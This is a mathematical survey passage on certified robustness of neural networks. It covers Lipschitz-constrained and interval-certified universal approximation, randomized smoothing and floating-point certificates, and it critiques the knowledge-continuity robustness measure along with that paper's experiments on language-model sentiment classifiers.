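The catch is $\kappa$, which can be extremely small. A network with one input and two tanh units has seven parameters, so the theorem asks for 15 samples. However one places them between 0 and 1, some point $c$ is at least 1/32 away from all of them. The function

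$$\tanh(1000(x-c)+1)-\tanh(1000(x-c)-1)$$

has a peak of height 1.52 at $c$ and falls off so fast that halving its output weights changes its value at every sample by less than $10^{-26}$. At the peak, the same change makes a difference of 0.76. The factor $1/\kappa$ must therefore be more than $10^{25}$ if the compact set includes these two networks. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so with realistic measurements the 15 samples could not tell the two apart.

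## Networks that are both universal and provably stable

Random samples cannot rule out a spike between them, so a proof of stability has to start from the network itself. One approach is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant stays below a known limit. Another is to compute bounds on the output over a whole region of inputs. Both approaches exclude many networks, and it is not obvious that the remaining ones can approximate every target.

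### What a limit on the slope rules out

A 1-Lipschitz function cannot closely approximate the target $2x$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The target rises by 2 and the approximation by at most 1, so the errors at the two ends add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 0.5. The function $x+0.5$ has a maximum error of exactly 0.5. The same argument works for any other Lipschitz bound and a target steeper than that bound, so a class of functions that all share one Lipschitz bound cannot be universal for continuous targets, whatever the architecture.

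Fotopoulos and Maragos (2025), in *Training Deep Morphological Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, encounter this obstacle in networks that only add constants and take maxima and minima. At almost every point, such a network is either flat or follows a single input with slope 1, so it cannot represent $2x_1$. It can approximate less steep functions, such as $x/2$ for $x\ge0$, which is the largest value of $\min(x-r,r)$ over all $r$. Taking the maximum over only $r=0,\,0.1,\,0.2$ and so on gives a broken line that stays within 0.05 of $x/2$, although its slope alternates between 0 and 1.

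Raising the Lipschitz limit $L$ lets a network fit steeper targets. The slope of $\sqrt x$ grows without bound near 0, so no network with a finite limit can fit it exactly. Between 0 and $1/(4L^2)$, the target rises by $1/(2L)$, while an $L$-Lipschitz function can rise by at most half that amount. The best $L$-Lipschitz approximation on the interval from 0 to 1 therefore has an error of $1/(8L)$, so reducing the error tenfold requires a limit ten times higher.

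For a fixed $L$, the useful question is whether $L$-Lipschitz networks can approximate every $L$-Lipschitz target function. Answering this for $L=1$ is enough, because one can divide the target by $L$ and then multiply the network's output by $L$.

### Maxima and minima as building blocks

The main tool is a restricted form of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2019). Let $X$ be a compact set with at least two points and $\mathcal{A}$ a set of 1-Lipschitz functions from $X$ to the real numbers. The lemma has two conditions:

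- $\mathcal{A}$ is a lattice, which means that it contains $\max(f,g)$ and $\min(f,g)$ whenever it contains $f$ and $g$.
- $\mathcal{A}$ separates points: for any two different points $x,y$ and any numbers with $|a-b|\le\|x-y\|$, some member has the value $a$ at $x$ and $b$ at $y$.

Then for every 1-Lipschitz target $f$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some member of $\mathcal{A}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ at every point of $X$.

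The proof approximates $f$ by taking minima and maxima of members. Given a point $x$, for each $y$ some member agrees with $f$ at both $x$ and $y$. The member and $f$ are both 1-Lipschitz, so their difference changes by at most twice the distance moved, and the member stays below $f+\varepsilon$ at all points less than $\varepsilon/2$ from $y$. Finitely many balls of this radius cover $X$. The minimum of the corresponding members stays below $f+\varepsilon$ everywhere and equals $f(x)$ at $x$. This minimum is also 1-Lipschitz, so it stays above $f-\varepsilon$ at all points less than $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. The maximum of such minima, one for the center of each ball in the cover, is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere. On an interval of length 1 with $\varepsilon=0.01$, this construction uses about a hundred balls and ten thousand members.

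To use the lemma, a network has to compute maxima and minima without raising its Lipschitz constant. Anil and colleagues do this with an activation called GroupSort, which divides the values of a layer's units into groups and sorts each group. In groups of two, the pair $(u,v)$ becomes $(\max(u,v),\min(u,v))$. Sorting never increases the distance between two vectors, and because it only rearranges values, it preserves the gradient's norm at almost every input. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with norm-constrained weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function that has a single output. Brau and colleagues note that this result applies when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate, and that it does not immediately extend to Euclidean distance.

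That theorem allows any number of layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) reduces the number to three by sorting all the units of a layer together. The argument uses the fact that every continuous piecewise-linear function is a minimum of maxima of its linear pieces. A three-layer network sorts twice and can discard values in between, whereas a two-layer network sorts once and then applies the same weights to the sorted values at every input. In the paper's experiments, two layers failed to fit a simple roof-shaped function of two inputs that three layers fitted well, but the paper does not prove that two layers are too few.

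One step in their proof needs repair. It separates two points that differ by $(1,1)$ using the linear function $z_1+z_2$, which changes by 2 between them and so is not 1-Lipschitz in the distance they use. The step works if it uses only the coordinate in which the two points differ most.

### Why plain ReLU layers fail on the absolute value

ReLU layers can also compute maxima, but limiting the norm of each layer reduces the slope too much. The usual formula for the absolute value, $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, uses two layers, each with a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives $|x|/2$, which has half the slope.

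Adding more units does not help, because with one hidden layer the slope changes by $|a_iw_i|$ at the knot of unit $i$, and these changes sum to at most $\|a\|\,\|w\|\le1$. The absolute value needs a change of 2, so the best such network has a uniform error of $1/4$ on the interval from −1 to 1. The function $|x|/2+1/4$ attains this error.

A deeper stack cannot represent $|x|$ exactly either. It would need a slope of 1 or −1 almost everywhere, and since no layer can amplify a change, no layer can lose any of it. A ReLU unit that is switched off loses any change that reaches it. Every first-layer unit that responds to $x$ must therefore stay switched on over the whole interval, which makes the layer's output a straight-line function of $x$. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the whole network would be a straight-line function of $x$ and could not equal $|x|$.

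A residual layer avoids this loss because it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use layers of the form

$$x\mapsto x-\tau W^\top\max(0,Wx+b),\qquad 0\le\tau\le\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}.$$

Wherever the layer is differentiable, its derivative is $I-\tau W^\top DW$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The derivative is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, $W=1$, $b=0$ and $\tau=2$, the layer computes $x-2\max(0,x)=-|x|$, and reversing the sign gives the absolute value that the plain stack could not represent. With two inputs and $W=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, the layer computes their maximum and minimum, so it sorts the pair.

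Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these layers can approximate every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance on a compact set, if both width and depth can grow. The theorem covers any such network that is 1-Lipschitz overall, with no limit on the linear map before the residual layers. Existing implementations hold the norm of that map at 1, and the theorem does not show that these more restricted networks are universal.

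The second theorem fixes this by limiting every layer explicitly and placing constrained linear maps between the residual layers. The width is then $d+3$ for $d$ inputs, or 787 for an image with 784 pixels. $d$ units carry the input forward, two hold the pair that the network is comparing, and the last keeps a running maximum. The network can compute the target's linear pieces one at a time, so a more complicated target takes more layers but no more width. These networks represent every piecewise-linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly.

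Brau and colleagues describe the problem as open for functions with several outputs. Murari and colleagues also approximate such functions, but their networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. One can approximate each of $c$ outputs with its own 1-Lipschitz network, but this only guarantees that the combined network has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt c$.

### Attention layers

None of these results covers the attention layers of a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on products of those vectors. Suppose there are two tokens with one number each, $t$ and $s$, and all the layer's weights are 1. The first output is

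$$\frac{e^{t^2}t+e^{ts}s}{e^{t^2}+e^{ts}},$$

and its derivative with respect to $t$ at $t=0$ is $1/2+s^2/4$. For $s=10$ this is 25.5, and for $s=100$ it is about 2,500. The slope has no upper limit over all inputs, though it does on any bounded set.

Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for dot-product attention. One computes the attention weights from squared distances, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

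### Classes with a gap between them

If there is a gap between the classes, a 1-Lipschitz score can change sign inside it, where there are no data. Suppose that inputs come from two classes $A$ and $B$ and that every point of $A$ is at least $2r$ from every point of $B$. Let

$$F(x)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(x,A)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $A$. Each distance is 1-Lipschitz, so $F$ is as well. On $A$ the second distance is 0 and the first at least $2r$, so $F\ge r$. On $B$, in the same way, $F\le-r$. The sign of $F$ is therefore right for every input and stays right under every perturbation shorter than $r$. If the closest points of the two classes are exactly $2r$ apart, no classifier can secure a larger radius, because the midpoint between them is within $r$ of both.

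In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues used distances to the classes in this way to show that accuracy and robustness are compatible on separated data. With more than two classes, the score of each class is minus the distance to it. Cohen and colleagues mention a related fact for finite datasets but give the necessary Lipschitz constant as $c/2$ for classes a distance $c$ apart. This must be a mistake for $2/c$ (with scores of 1 and −1), since closer classes require a steeper function.

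Because $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, a network of the kind Murari and colleagues describe can approximate it within any $\varepsilon<r$. Its output is at least $r-\varepsilon$ on $A$ and at most $-(r-\varepsilon)$ on $B$. With classes 0.2 apart and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the network classifies every input correctly, and no perturbation shorter than 0.09 changes its classification. If the classes touch or some labels are random, the gap is zero and the construction gives no guarantee.

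The gap also has to hold for the whole distribution. Any finite sample in which identical inputs have identical labels has some gap, and a classifier built from distances to the sample points would be stable at every point in that sample but could still misclassify new inputs.

### From margin to radius

For several classes, the certified radius is $\text{margin}/(\sqrt2\,L)$ if the vector of scores $S$ is $L$-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. The $\sqrt2$ appears because the lead of one class over another, $S_i-S_j$, is the inner product of $S$ with a vector of length $\sqrt2$ (a 1 in place $i$, a −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere). If instead each score is $L$-Lipschitz separately, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the lead by up to $2L\|\delta\|$, and the radius is $\text{margin}/(2L)$. The open problem about several outputs therefore affects a classifier's certified radius by at most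 a factor of $\sqrt2$. The radius is also $\text{margin}/(2L)$ if one measures both inputs and scores by their largest coordinate. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 with $L=1$ give a certified radius of 0.5.

A large margin guarantees little robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for an ordinary network, ResNet-56, and for a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet's margin at the photograph is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

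Cross-entropy contributes to this because it keeps falling as the scores grow. In the example with classes 0.2 apart, an input at the edge of its class has a score of 0.1. If we multiply the score by $k$, the loss at that input is $\log(1+e^{-0.1k})$:

| Scale $k$ | Score | Cross-entropy | Lipschitz constant | Secured radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 10 | 0.1 |
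| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 100 | 0.1 |

With $k=1$ the classifier makes no mistakes and has the best possible radius, but its loss at this input is barely below 0.693, the loss from giving each class a probability of one half. Scaling up the classifier brings the loss closer to zero without ever reaching it, so no setting of an unconstrained network minimizes the loss, and its Lipschitz constant can grow for as long as training continues. Louis Béthune and colleagues pointed this out in 2022.

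Scaling every score equally is harmless because it leaves the radius unchanged. But a network can also raise its scores at the training inputs by becoming steeper around them, which lowers cross-entropy just as moving the decision boundary farther away does. A 1-Lipschitz network can only move the boundary, and the designer then chooses the scale. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature, which corresponds to a smaller $k$, improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces ordinary accuracy. A hinge loss of the form $\max(0,\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-\text{margin})$ also avoids the endless growth, because it is zero once the margin certifies the radius $\varepsilon$.

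### Averaging over Gaussian noise

Averaging an existing classifier's predictions over Gaussian noise can also make it stable without changing its weights. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier predicts a given class and 0 elsewhere, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the average of $f(x+\sigma Z)$, where $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. However erratic $f$ is, the transformed average $\Phi^{-1}(\hat f(x))$ is $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz. A half-space reaches this bound. If $f$ is 1 exactly where $x_1>0$, then $\hat f(x)=\Phi(x_1/\sigma)$, and the transformed average is $x_1/\sigma$, which has slope $1/\sigma$.

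If the noisy copies of an input fall into the leading class with probability $p_A$ and into the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the certified radius is

$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function with 100 narrow spikes, thresholded at $1/2$, gave a wrong label within 0.005 of every input. But only 0.05% of inputs have a wrong label, so adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.05$ to any input produces a wrong label only about 0.05% of the time. A classifier that takes the majority label over this noise therefore predicts the right label everywhere, with a certified radius of about 0.16.

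The averaging would also erase a real class that occupied regions much narrower than the noise. Since there is no formula for $\hat f$, one has to estimate the probabilities from many noisy copies of each input. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and Brau and colleagues note that higher confidence takes more computation.

### Bounds for a whole box of inputs

Interval analysis gives another kind of certificate. It starts with a box, which is a range of values for each input coordinate, and computes a range for every unit in turn. The sum of $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ is $[a+c,b+d]$, multiplying by a negative number swaps the endpoints, and ReLU applies to each endpoint separately. The final range contains every output the network can produce on the box, but it may be much too wide because the method ignores dependence between units.

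Two units are enough to show this. Let the target be 1 for negative inputs, $1-x$ between 0 and 1, and 0 above 1. The two networks

$$1-\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\,1-\max(0,x))$$

both compute it exactly. In the network on the left the units work side by side, and in the one on the right each unit works on the result of the previous one.

| Inputs | True range of outputs | Computed range, side by side | Computed range, in sequence |
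|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 |

When $x$ is above 1, the two terms of the side-by-side network cancel exactly, but interval analysis treats them as if they could vary independently. In the other network $x$ appears only once, so the computed range is exact for every box. The product of the layers' norms is also lower, 1 instead of 2. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and be equally robust, even though robustness is easy to prove for only one of them.

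For every continuous target there is a network with an easy proof. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for any continuous $f$ on a compact set and any $\delta>0$, some ReLU network has the following property. For every box on which the true range of $f$ is $[l,u]$, the computed range $N$ satisfies

$$[l+\delta,\,u-\delta]\subseteq N\subseteq[l-\delta,\,u+\delta].$$

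If the box is a single point, this is ordinary uniform approximation. If the target score stays above 0.6 under every allowed perturbation and $\delta=0.05$, the computed lower bound is at least 0.55, so interval arithmetic alone is enough to prove that the score never drops below $1/2$. A box represents perturbations that change each coordinate by a limited amount, and boxes can also cover other shapes.

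Baader and colleagues cut the target horizontally into slices of height $\delta/2$ and build a separate network for each slice, because the imprecision in the many terms of an ordinary sum of bumps could add up. Each network adds bumps over the regions where the target rises above the slice and clips the total at 1, so its computed range stays between 0 and 1. The computed output is exactly 1 for slices well below the target's range on the box and exactly 0 for slices well above it. At most two slices at each end of the range can be imprecise, which limits the total error to $\delta$. In their example, $f(x)=3x-x^3$ with five slices and $\delta=1.6$, the computed range for inputs from −1 to 1 is −2 to 1.2, and the true range of the target is −2 to 2.

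*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to "squashable" activations, which can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off on both sides. Sigmoid and tanh already level off on both sides. For ReLU, the paper uses $\max(0,1-\max(0,-x))$, which is the network of two units in sequence with the sign of $x$ reversed. Multiplying the input by a large number turns such a function into a near-step, and near-steps can be combined into indicators of boxes.

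Both constructions grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the target changes by no more than the largest change in any pixel, and $\delta$ is 0.1. Baader and colleagues' construction then needs grid cells with sides of 0.05. For 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, that makes $20^{784}$ cells, or about $10^{1020}$. Smaller networks may exist, and how many parameters a stable fit requires is a separate problem.

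Wang and colleagues also show that no efficient general construction exists if coNP is not contained in NP, a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their argument concerns the task of finding both ends of the range of a network with outputs between 0 and 1, with an error of at most $\delta$. For $\delta\ge1/2$, answering $1/2$ for both ends is enough. For any smaller $\delta$, the task is harder than the NP-complete problems, because networks can encode logical formulas. If $X$ and $Y$ are 0 or 1, a step unit applied to $X+Y-1.5$ computes "and", and one applied to $X+Y-0.5$ computes "or". The maximum of the resulting network then shows whether any assignment of truth values makes the formula true. A fast method for turning any network into an equivalent one with precise intervals would also solve this task, because a single interval pass through the new network would give the range. Even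 someone with a robust network may therefore be unable to find a provably robust version of it in reasonable time. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to convert.

### Rounding errors

All these theorems assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in a published program for Lipschitz certificates. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common method of computing spectral norms adds to the risk because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large.

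Rounding also breaks the constructions for interval analysis. Baader and colleagues compute the smaller of two numbers from their sum and differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1+2^{-24}$ rounds to 1, so the formula does not return the smaller of $1$ and $2^{-24}$.

In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a construction that works with rounding and prove a stronger theorem than the one for real numbers. For any target, even a discontinuous one, there is a floating-point network whose computed range on every box of inputs between −1 and 1 is exactly the range of the rounded target, with $\delta=0$. This is possible because a computer has only finitely many inputs, whereas exact ranges over the real numbers are impossible even for some simple piecewise-linear targets. The number of inputs is still very large, since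 about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers lie between −1 and 1 and each pixel of an image could take any of these values.

The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and several other common activations. It also covers the identity function, which could only produce straight lines and planes in exact arithmetic but becomes non-linear through rounding errors. The theorem implies that if any robust classifier exists for a set of inputs, some floating-point network makes the same predictions on that set and interval analysis proves its robustness. The proof applies to one particular order of additions. Floating-point sums depend on the order, so hardware that adds the same numbers in another order runs a slightly different network.

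### Yao's claim that failure is inescapable

In a 2025 preprint, Yao claims that catastrophic failure is inescapable for universal approximators. This is true of the class in one sense, because a class that approximates every continuous function must also approximate the dangerous ones. Its members also cannot share a limit on their slopes, as the target $2x$ showed. If accuracy means a small average loss, the class also contains accurate functions with a large error next to every input.

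Failure would be inescapable, however, only if every sufficiently accurate network failed, and the theorems provide some that do not. Suppose that failure means an output above 1 and that the target never exceeds 0.9 on some compact set of inputs. Any network with a uniform error below 0.1 then stays below 1 on the whole set, so no perturbation within the set can make it fail. The theorem of Baader and colleagues, with $\delta=0.05$, gives a network for which interval analysis proves an upper bound of 0.95 on every box in the set. For classes separated by a gap, there is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes no mistakes and has almost the largest possible robustness radius.

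Networks whose weights are close enough to those of these members behave almost the same way. The output of a ReLU network depends continuously on its weights, so on a compact set, a small enough change to the weights changes the output by less than 0.01 everywhere. If the output stayed below 0.95 on that set before the change, it stays below 0.96 afterward.

Failure is unavoidable in some cases. If the target exceeds 1 somewhere, an accurate network will also exceed 1 or come close to it, and where classes touch, no classifier is robust for inputs at the boundary. The theorems also do not apply outside the compact set. The results proved here are compatible with a weaker claim, that people will rarely find the safe networks in practice, and the hardness result of Wang and colleagues gives that claim some support. But it is a claim about search and training, and it does not follow from universality.

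## Robustness measured in the network's own representation

Certificates based on Lipschitz constants need a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. Sun and colleagues instead measure the distance between the lists of numbers that a hidden layer computes for two inputs. They call the resulting kind of stability knowledge continuity and argue that requiring it does not reduce what a class of models can approximate. This is largely true because, in many settings, every function with a low average loss is automatically knowledge continuous, even if it has errors next to every input.

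### Loss differences and hidden distances

Write $f^k(x)$ for the representation of input $x$ at layer $k$, $d_k$ for a distance between representations at that layer, and $L$ for the loss. The $k$-volatility of an example $(x,y)$ is

$$\sigma_f^k(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\substack{(x',y')\sim\mathcal{D}\\ f(x')\ne f(x)}}\left[\frac{|L(f(x),y)-L(f(x'),y')|}{d_k(f^k(x),f^k(x'))}\right].$$

A function is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous at layer $k$ if its average volatility over the data distribution is below $\varepsilon$.

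Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and the loss is the 0-1 loss. Two reviews with different predictions, one correct and one incorrect, contribute $1/2$ if their representations are 2 apart, and 10 if they are 0.1 apart. Two correctly classified reviews contribute nothing, however close they are, because both losses are 0. A perfect classifier therefore has zero volatility at every layer and for every choice of distance, even if tiny changes to a review can reverse its prediction.

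The value also depends on the scale of the layer. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and divide the next layer's weights by 1,000 without changing any output. If distance is Euclidean, this divides the volatility measured between the two layers by 1,000. Cosine distance avoids this problem because it compares only directions. With either distance, a guarantee about the hidden layer does not cover small input changes unless one also knows how far such a change can move the representation.

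The restriction to pairs with different outputs prevents division by zero, since two inputs with the same representation must produce the same output. But the formula does not make clear whether the excluded pairs count as zero or are left out of the average. The proofs fit the first reading, which we use unless stated otherwise.

### A distance of 1 between any two inputs

Proposition 4.3 states that for every target, a universal class contains functions whose average loss and average volatility both go to zero. The proof takes the input itself as the hidden layer and sets the distance between any two different inputs to 1. It then picks a function with an average loss below $\varepsilon/2$. The difference between two losses is at most their sum, so

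$$\mathbb{E}\,|L(f(x),y)-L(f(x'),y')|\le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,L(f(x),y)<\varepsilon.$$

With every distance equal to 1, the left-hand side is at least as large as the average volatility.

This proof uses only the average loss. The function with 100 narrow spikes has an average squared loss of 0.00033, so its volatility in the proof's metric is at most 0.00067, although every input is within 0.005 of one where the error is 1. No change to the input is small in this metric, because changing one pixel slightly moves an image as far as replacing it with another image.

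Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They call such metrics "unreasonable" because robustness becomes trivial under them, and they point out that raising the common distance from 1 to a larger number makes the volatility arbitrarily small. The proposition therefore cannot support their broader conclusion that robustness should not hinder performance.

The proof also has two technical gaps. The first is that the paper's definition requires the map from the inputs to the hidden layer to be measurable. If all distances between distinct points are 1, every subset of the hidden space is open, so the identity map on an interval is not measurable. The proof still works for texts or image files, because there are only countably many of them. The second gap arises if the average covers only pairs with different outputs. Suppose the correct label is always 0 and a classifier wrongly predicts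 1 for a small share of inputs. Whenever two inputs get different predictions, one prediction is correct and the other is wrong, so the volatility is 1, however rare the errors are.

### Continuous targets and ordinary distances

Proposition 4.4 uses an ordinary metric on the inputs. It assumes that the inputs form a compact metric space $X$, the outputs lie in the same space, and the loss is Lipschitz in both arguments. The average inverse distance between two random inputs, $\mathbb{E}\,d(x,x')^{-1}$, must also be finite. Under these assumptions, the proposition states that some universal class for the continuous targets consists of functions with finite volatility.

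The proof approximates each target with Lipschitz functions $f_n$. If $f_n$ has Lipschitz constant $C_n$, the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$ and $X$ has diameter $b$, then the average volatility is at most

$$KC_n+Kb\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x,x')^{-1}.$$

Each value is finite, but the bound can grow without limit as the approximation improves. As with the square-root target, reducing the error tenfold can require a slope ten times as steep, which makes the first term ten times as large.

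A better bound follows from the same assumptions. If $f_n$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere, every loss lies between 0 and $K\varepsilon$, so any two losses differ by at most $K\varepsilon$. The average volatility is therefore at most $K\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,d(x,x')^{-1}$, which goes to zero with the error. This bound does not depend on the slope of $f_n$. For inputs spread evenly over the unit square, the average inverse distance is about 2.97. With $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the volatility is at most 0.03, whether the approximation is smooth or has a ripple with a slope of 100.

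Another weak point in the proof is its use of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns real-valued functions, to show that Lipschitz maps from $X$ to itself approximate all continuous ones. If $X$ is a cube, approximating each coordinate separately and clipping the result repairs this step, but on some other compact spaces the claim is false. Suppose that $X$ consists of a line segment and, some distance away, a Koch curve, a fractal with infinite length between any two of its points. Every Lipschitz map from the segment into the curve is constant, so none of them approximates a continuous map that traces out the whole curve.

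Sun and colleagues interpret the condition on inverse distances as a requirement that the data be sparse. For continuous data, what matters is mostly dimension. With inputs uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs more than $s$ apart contribute

$$\int_s^1\frac{2(1-t)}{t}\,dt=2\ln(1/s)-2+2s$$

to the average, which grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. In the plane, few pairs are close together, because the area within distance $t$ of a point is only $\pi t^2$. If the density is at most $C$, the inputs within distance 1 of a given point contribute at most $2\pi C$ to its average inverse distance, and the rest contribute at most 1. The same argument works in higher dimensions. Images that all lie along one smooth curve in pixel space would still fail the condition, despite having thousands of coordinates.

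### Mislabelled slabs with almost no volatility

Proposition 4.4 at least uses a distance that is small for small changes. The following test, which we devised ourselves, shows that low volatility in this distance still does not imply robustness.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and belong to two equally common classes. We start with a classifier that is always right and reverse its label on 100 equally spaced vertical strips (slabs in more dimensions), each 0.000005 wide. As with the thresholded spikes, the error rate is only 0.05%, but every input is within 0.005 of a mislabelled one.

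Let $\ell(x)$ be the 0-1 loss at $x$, let $\eta$ be the error rate, and let $A$ be the largest value that the average inverse distance from a fixed point to a random input can take. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac{|\ell(x)-\ell(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}\le\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\ell(x)+\ell(x')}{\|x-x'\|}=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\frac{1}{\|x-x'\|}\right]\le2A\eta.$$

In the unit square, $A$ is about 3.53, its value at the centre. With $\eta=0.0005$, the volatility is at most 0.0035. Making the strips ten times narrower divides this bound by ten, but every input is still within about 0.005 of an error.

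Counting only pairs with different outputs does not change this result. If excluded pairs count as zero, excluding them cannot raise the volatility. If the average covers only the remaining pairs, the bound must be divided by their share. The classes are equally common, so at least a share $1/2-\eta$ of inputs has a different predicted label from any given input, and the bound becomes $2A\eta/(1/2-\eta)$, or about 0.0071. The test also works on a line, even though the average inverse distance is infinite there, because inputs in the same strip have the same loss and the closest pairs therefore mostly contribute nothing. With the same 100 strips as intervals, the volatility is at most about 0.026.

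The bound $2A\eta$ holds for any arrangement of errors if $A$ is finite. In high dimension, it gives almost no information beyond the error rate. For 3,072 independent standard normal coordinates, $A$ is about $1/55$, so a classifier with a 1% error rate has a volatility of at most 0.00036. Yet at least half of all inputs are close to an error, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Averaging over random pairs misses these nearby errors because a random pair almost never consists of an input and a slightly altered copy.

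### Certificates from averages

The same problem affects two certificates that Sun and colleagues derive from low volatility. Their main theorem, Theorem 4.1, concerns the data points whose representation is within $\delta$ of a set $S$ of examples. It bounds the share of these points whose loss differs on average by more than $t$ from that of a random example. If the average volatility is below $\varepsilon$, the bound is $\varepsilon\delta/t$ divided by a factor that depends on $\delta$, the probability of $S$ and the diameter of the hidden space.

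This cannot hold as printed. Let $S$ be the mislabelled strips, use the 0-1 loss, and set $t=1/2$. As $\delta$ shrinks, almost all points within $\delta$ of $S$ are mislabelled, so the share approaches 1 while the bound approaches 0. The proof wrongly assumes that a point close to $S$ is close to every example it is compared with.

The second certificate, Corollary 4.7, concerns changes to the input. Under extra assumptions about the layers and the loss, low volatility limits the average slope between random pairs of inputs. Markov's inequality then limits how many pairs have a slope above a given threshold. The proof treats the network as if no pair exceeded that threshold and applies the usual formula for turning a margin into a radius. But the few steep pairs may be the ones that pair an input with its adversarial example.

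### A conjecture about dimension

The metric with all distances equal to 1 has infinite Hausdorff dimension on an uncountable set of inputs. Hausdorff dimension extends ordinary dimension to irregular sets, and is 1 for a line segment and 2 for a square. In Conjecture 4.5, Sun and colleagues propose that Proposition 4.3 no longer holds if hidden spaces must have finite Hausdorff dimension. They conjecture that, for any target, no sequence of functions with such hidden spaces achieves both arbitrarily small error and arbitrarily small volatility.

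They leave the question open, but the conjecture is false as written. A universal class may contain the target itself, which has zero loss and therefore zero volatility in every metric. The conjecture is still false if the target is excluded. On the unit square, which has dimension 2, the bound $2A\eta$ shows that any sequence of classifiers whose error rates go to zero also has volatility going to zero. On a line, measuring distance by $\sqrt{|x-x'|}$ gives an interval Hausdorff dimension 2 and makes the average inverse distance finite. The space of texts has dimension 0 even under the metric from Proposition 4.3, because it is countable.

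A different conjecture might still be interesting, but limiting the dimension would not be enough. The strips pass the test even when the hidden layer just copies the input, so a useful condition would also have to bound the worst nearby change instead of averaging over random pairs.

### Experiments on film reviews

Volatility could still be a useful warning sign for trained networks, which need not resemble the strips. Sun and colleagues tested this on seven language models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 families, all small by today's standards. They trained each model to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with similar ones until the prediction changes.

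A model's volatility, averaged over its layers, explained 35% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded ($R^2=0.35$). The paper calls this a strong correlation, but with only seven models, unrelated quantities would correlate at least this strongly about one time in six. Adding the size and type of each model raised $R^2$ to 0.48, which means little because the regression then had five variables for seven models. Volatility also fell as models got larger, so some of its predictive power may come from size.

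For transformers, the hidden distances were measured either between the last tokens' vectors or between the averages of all token vectors. In the middle of the network, these summaries leave out information that later layers use. Two reviews can therefore have the same summary but different predictions, which the formal definition rules out.

The second set of experiments added a volatility penalty to the training loss. At each step, the algorithm picks a hidden layer at random, compares the examples in the current batch in pairs, and averages their loss differences divided by their distances. It does not search for adversarial examples, and Sun and colleagues report that it trained up to twice as fast as training on TextFooler's altered reviews and up to three times as fast as ALUM, which trains against small changes to the word vectors. Accuracy on reviews under attack by TextFooler was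 as follows:

| Model | Ordinary training | Training on altered reviews | ALUM | Volatility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.9% | 69.2% | 56.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 63.9% | 64.5% | 49.4% | 87.8% |
| T5 | 53.9% | 77.8% | 67.1% | 89.3% |

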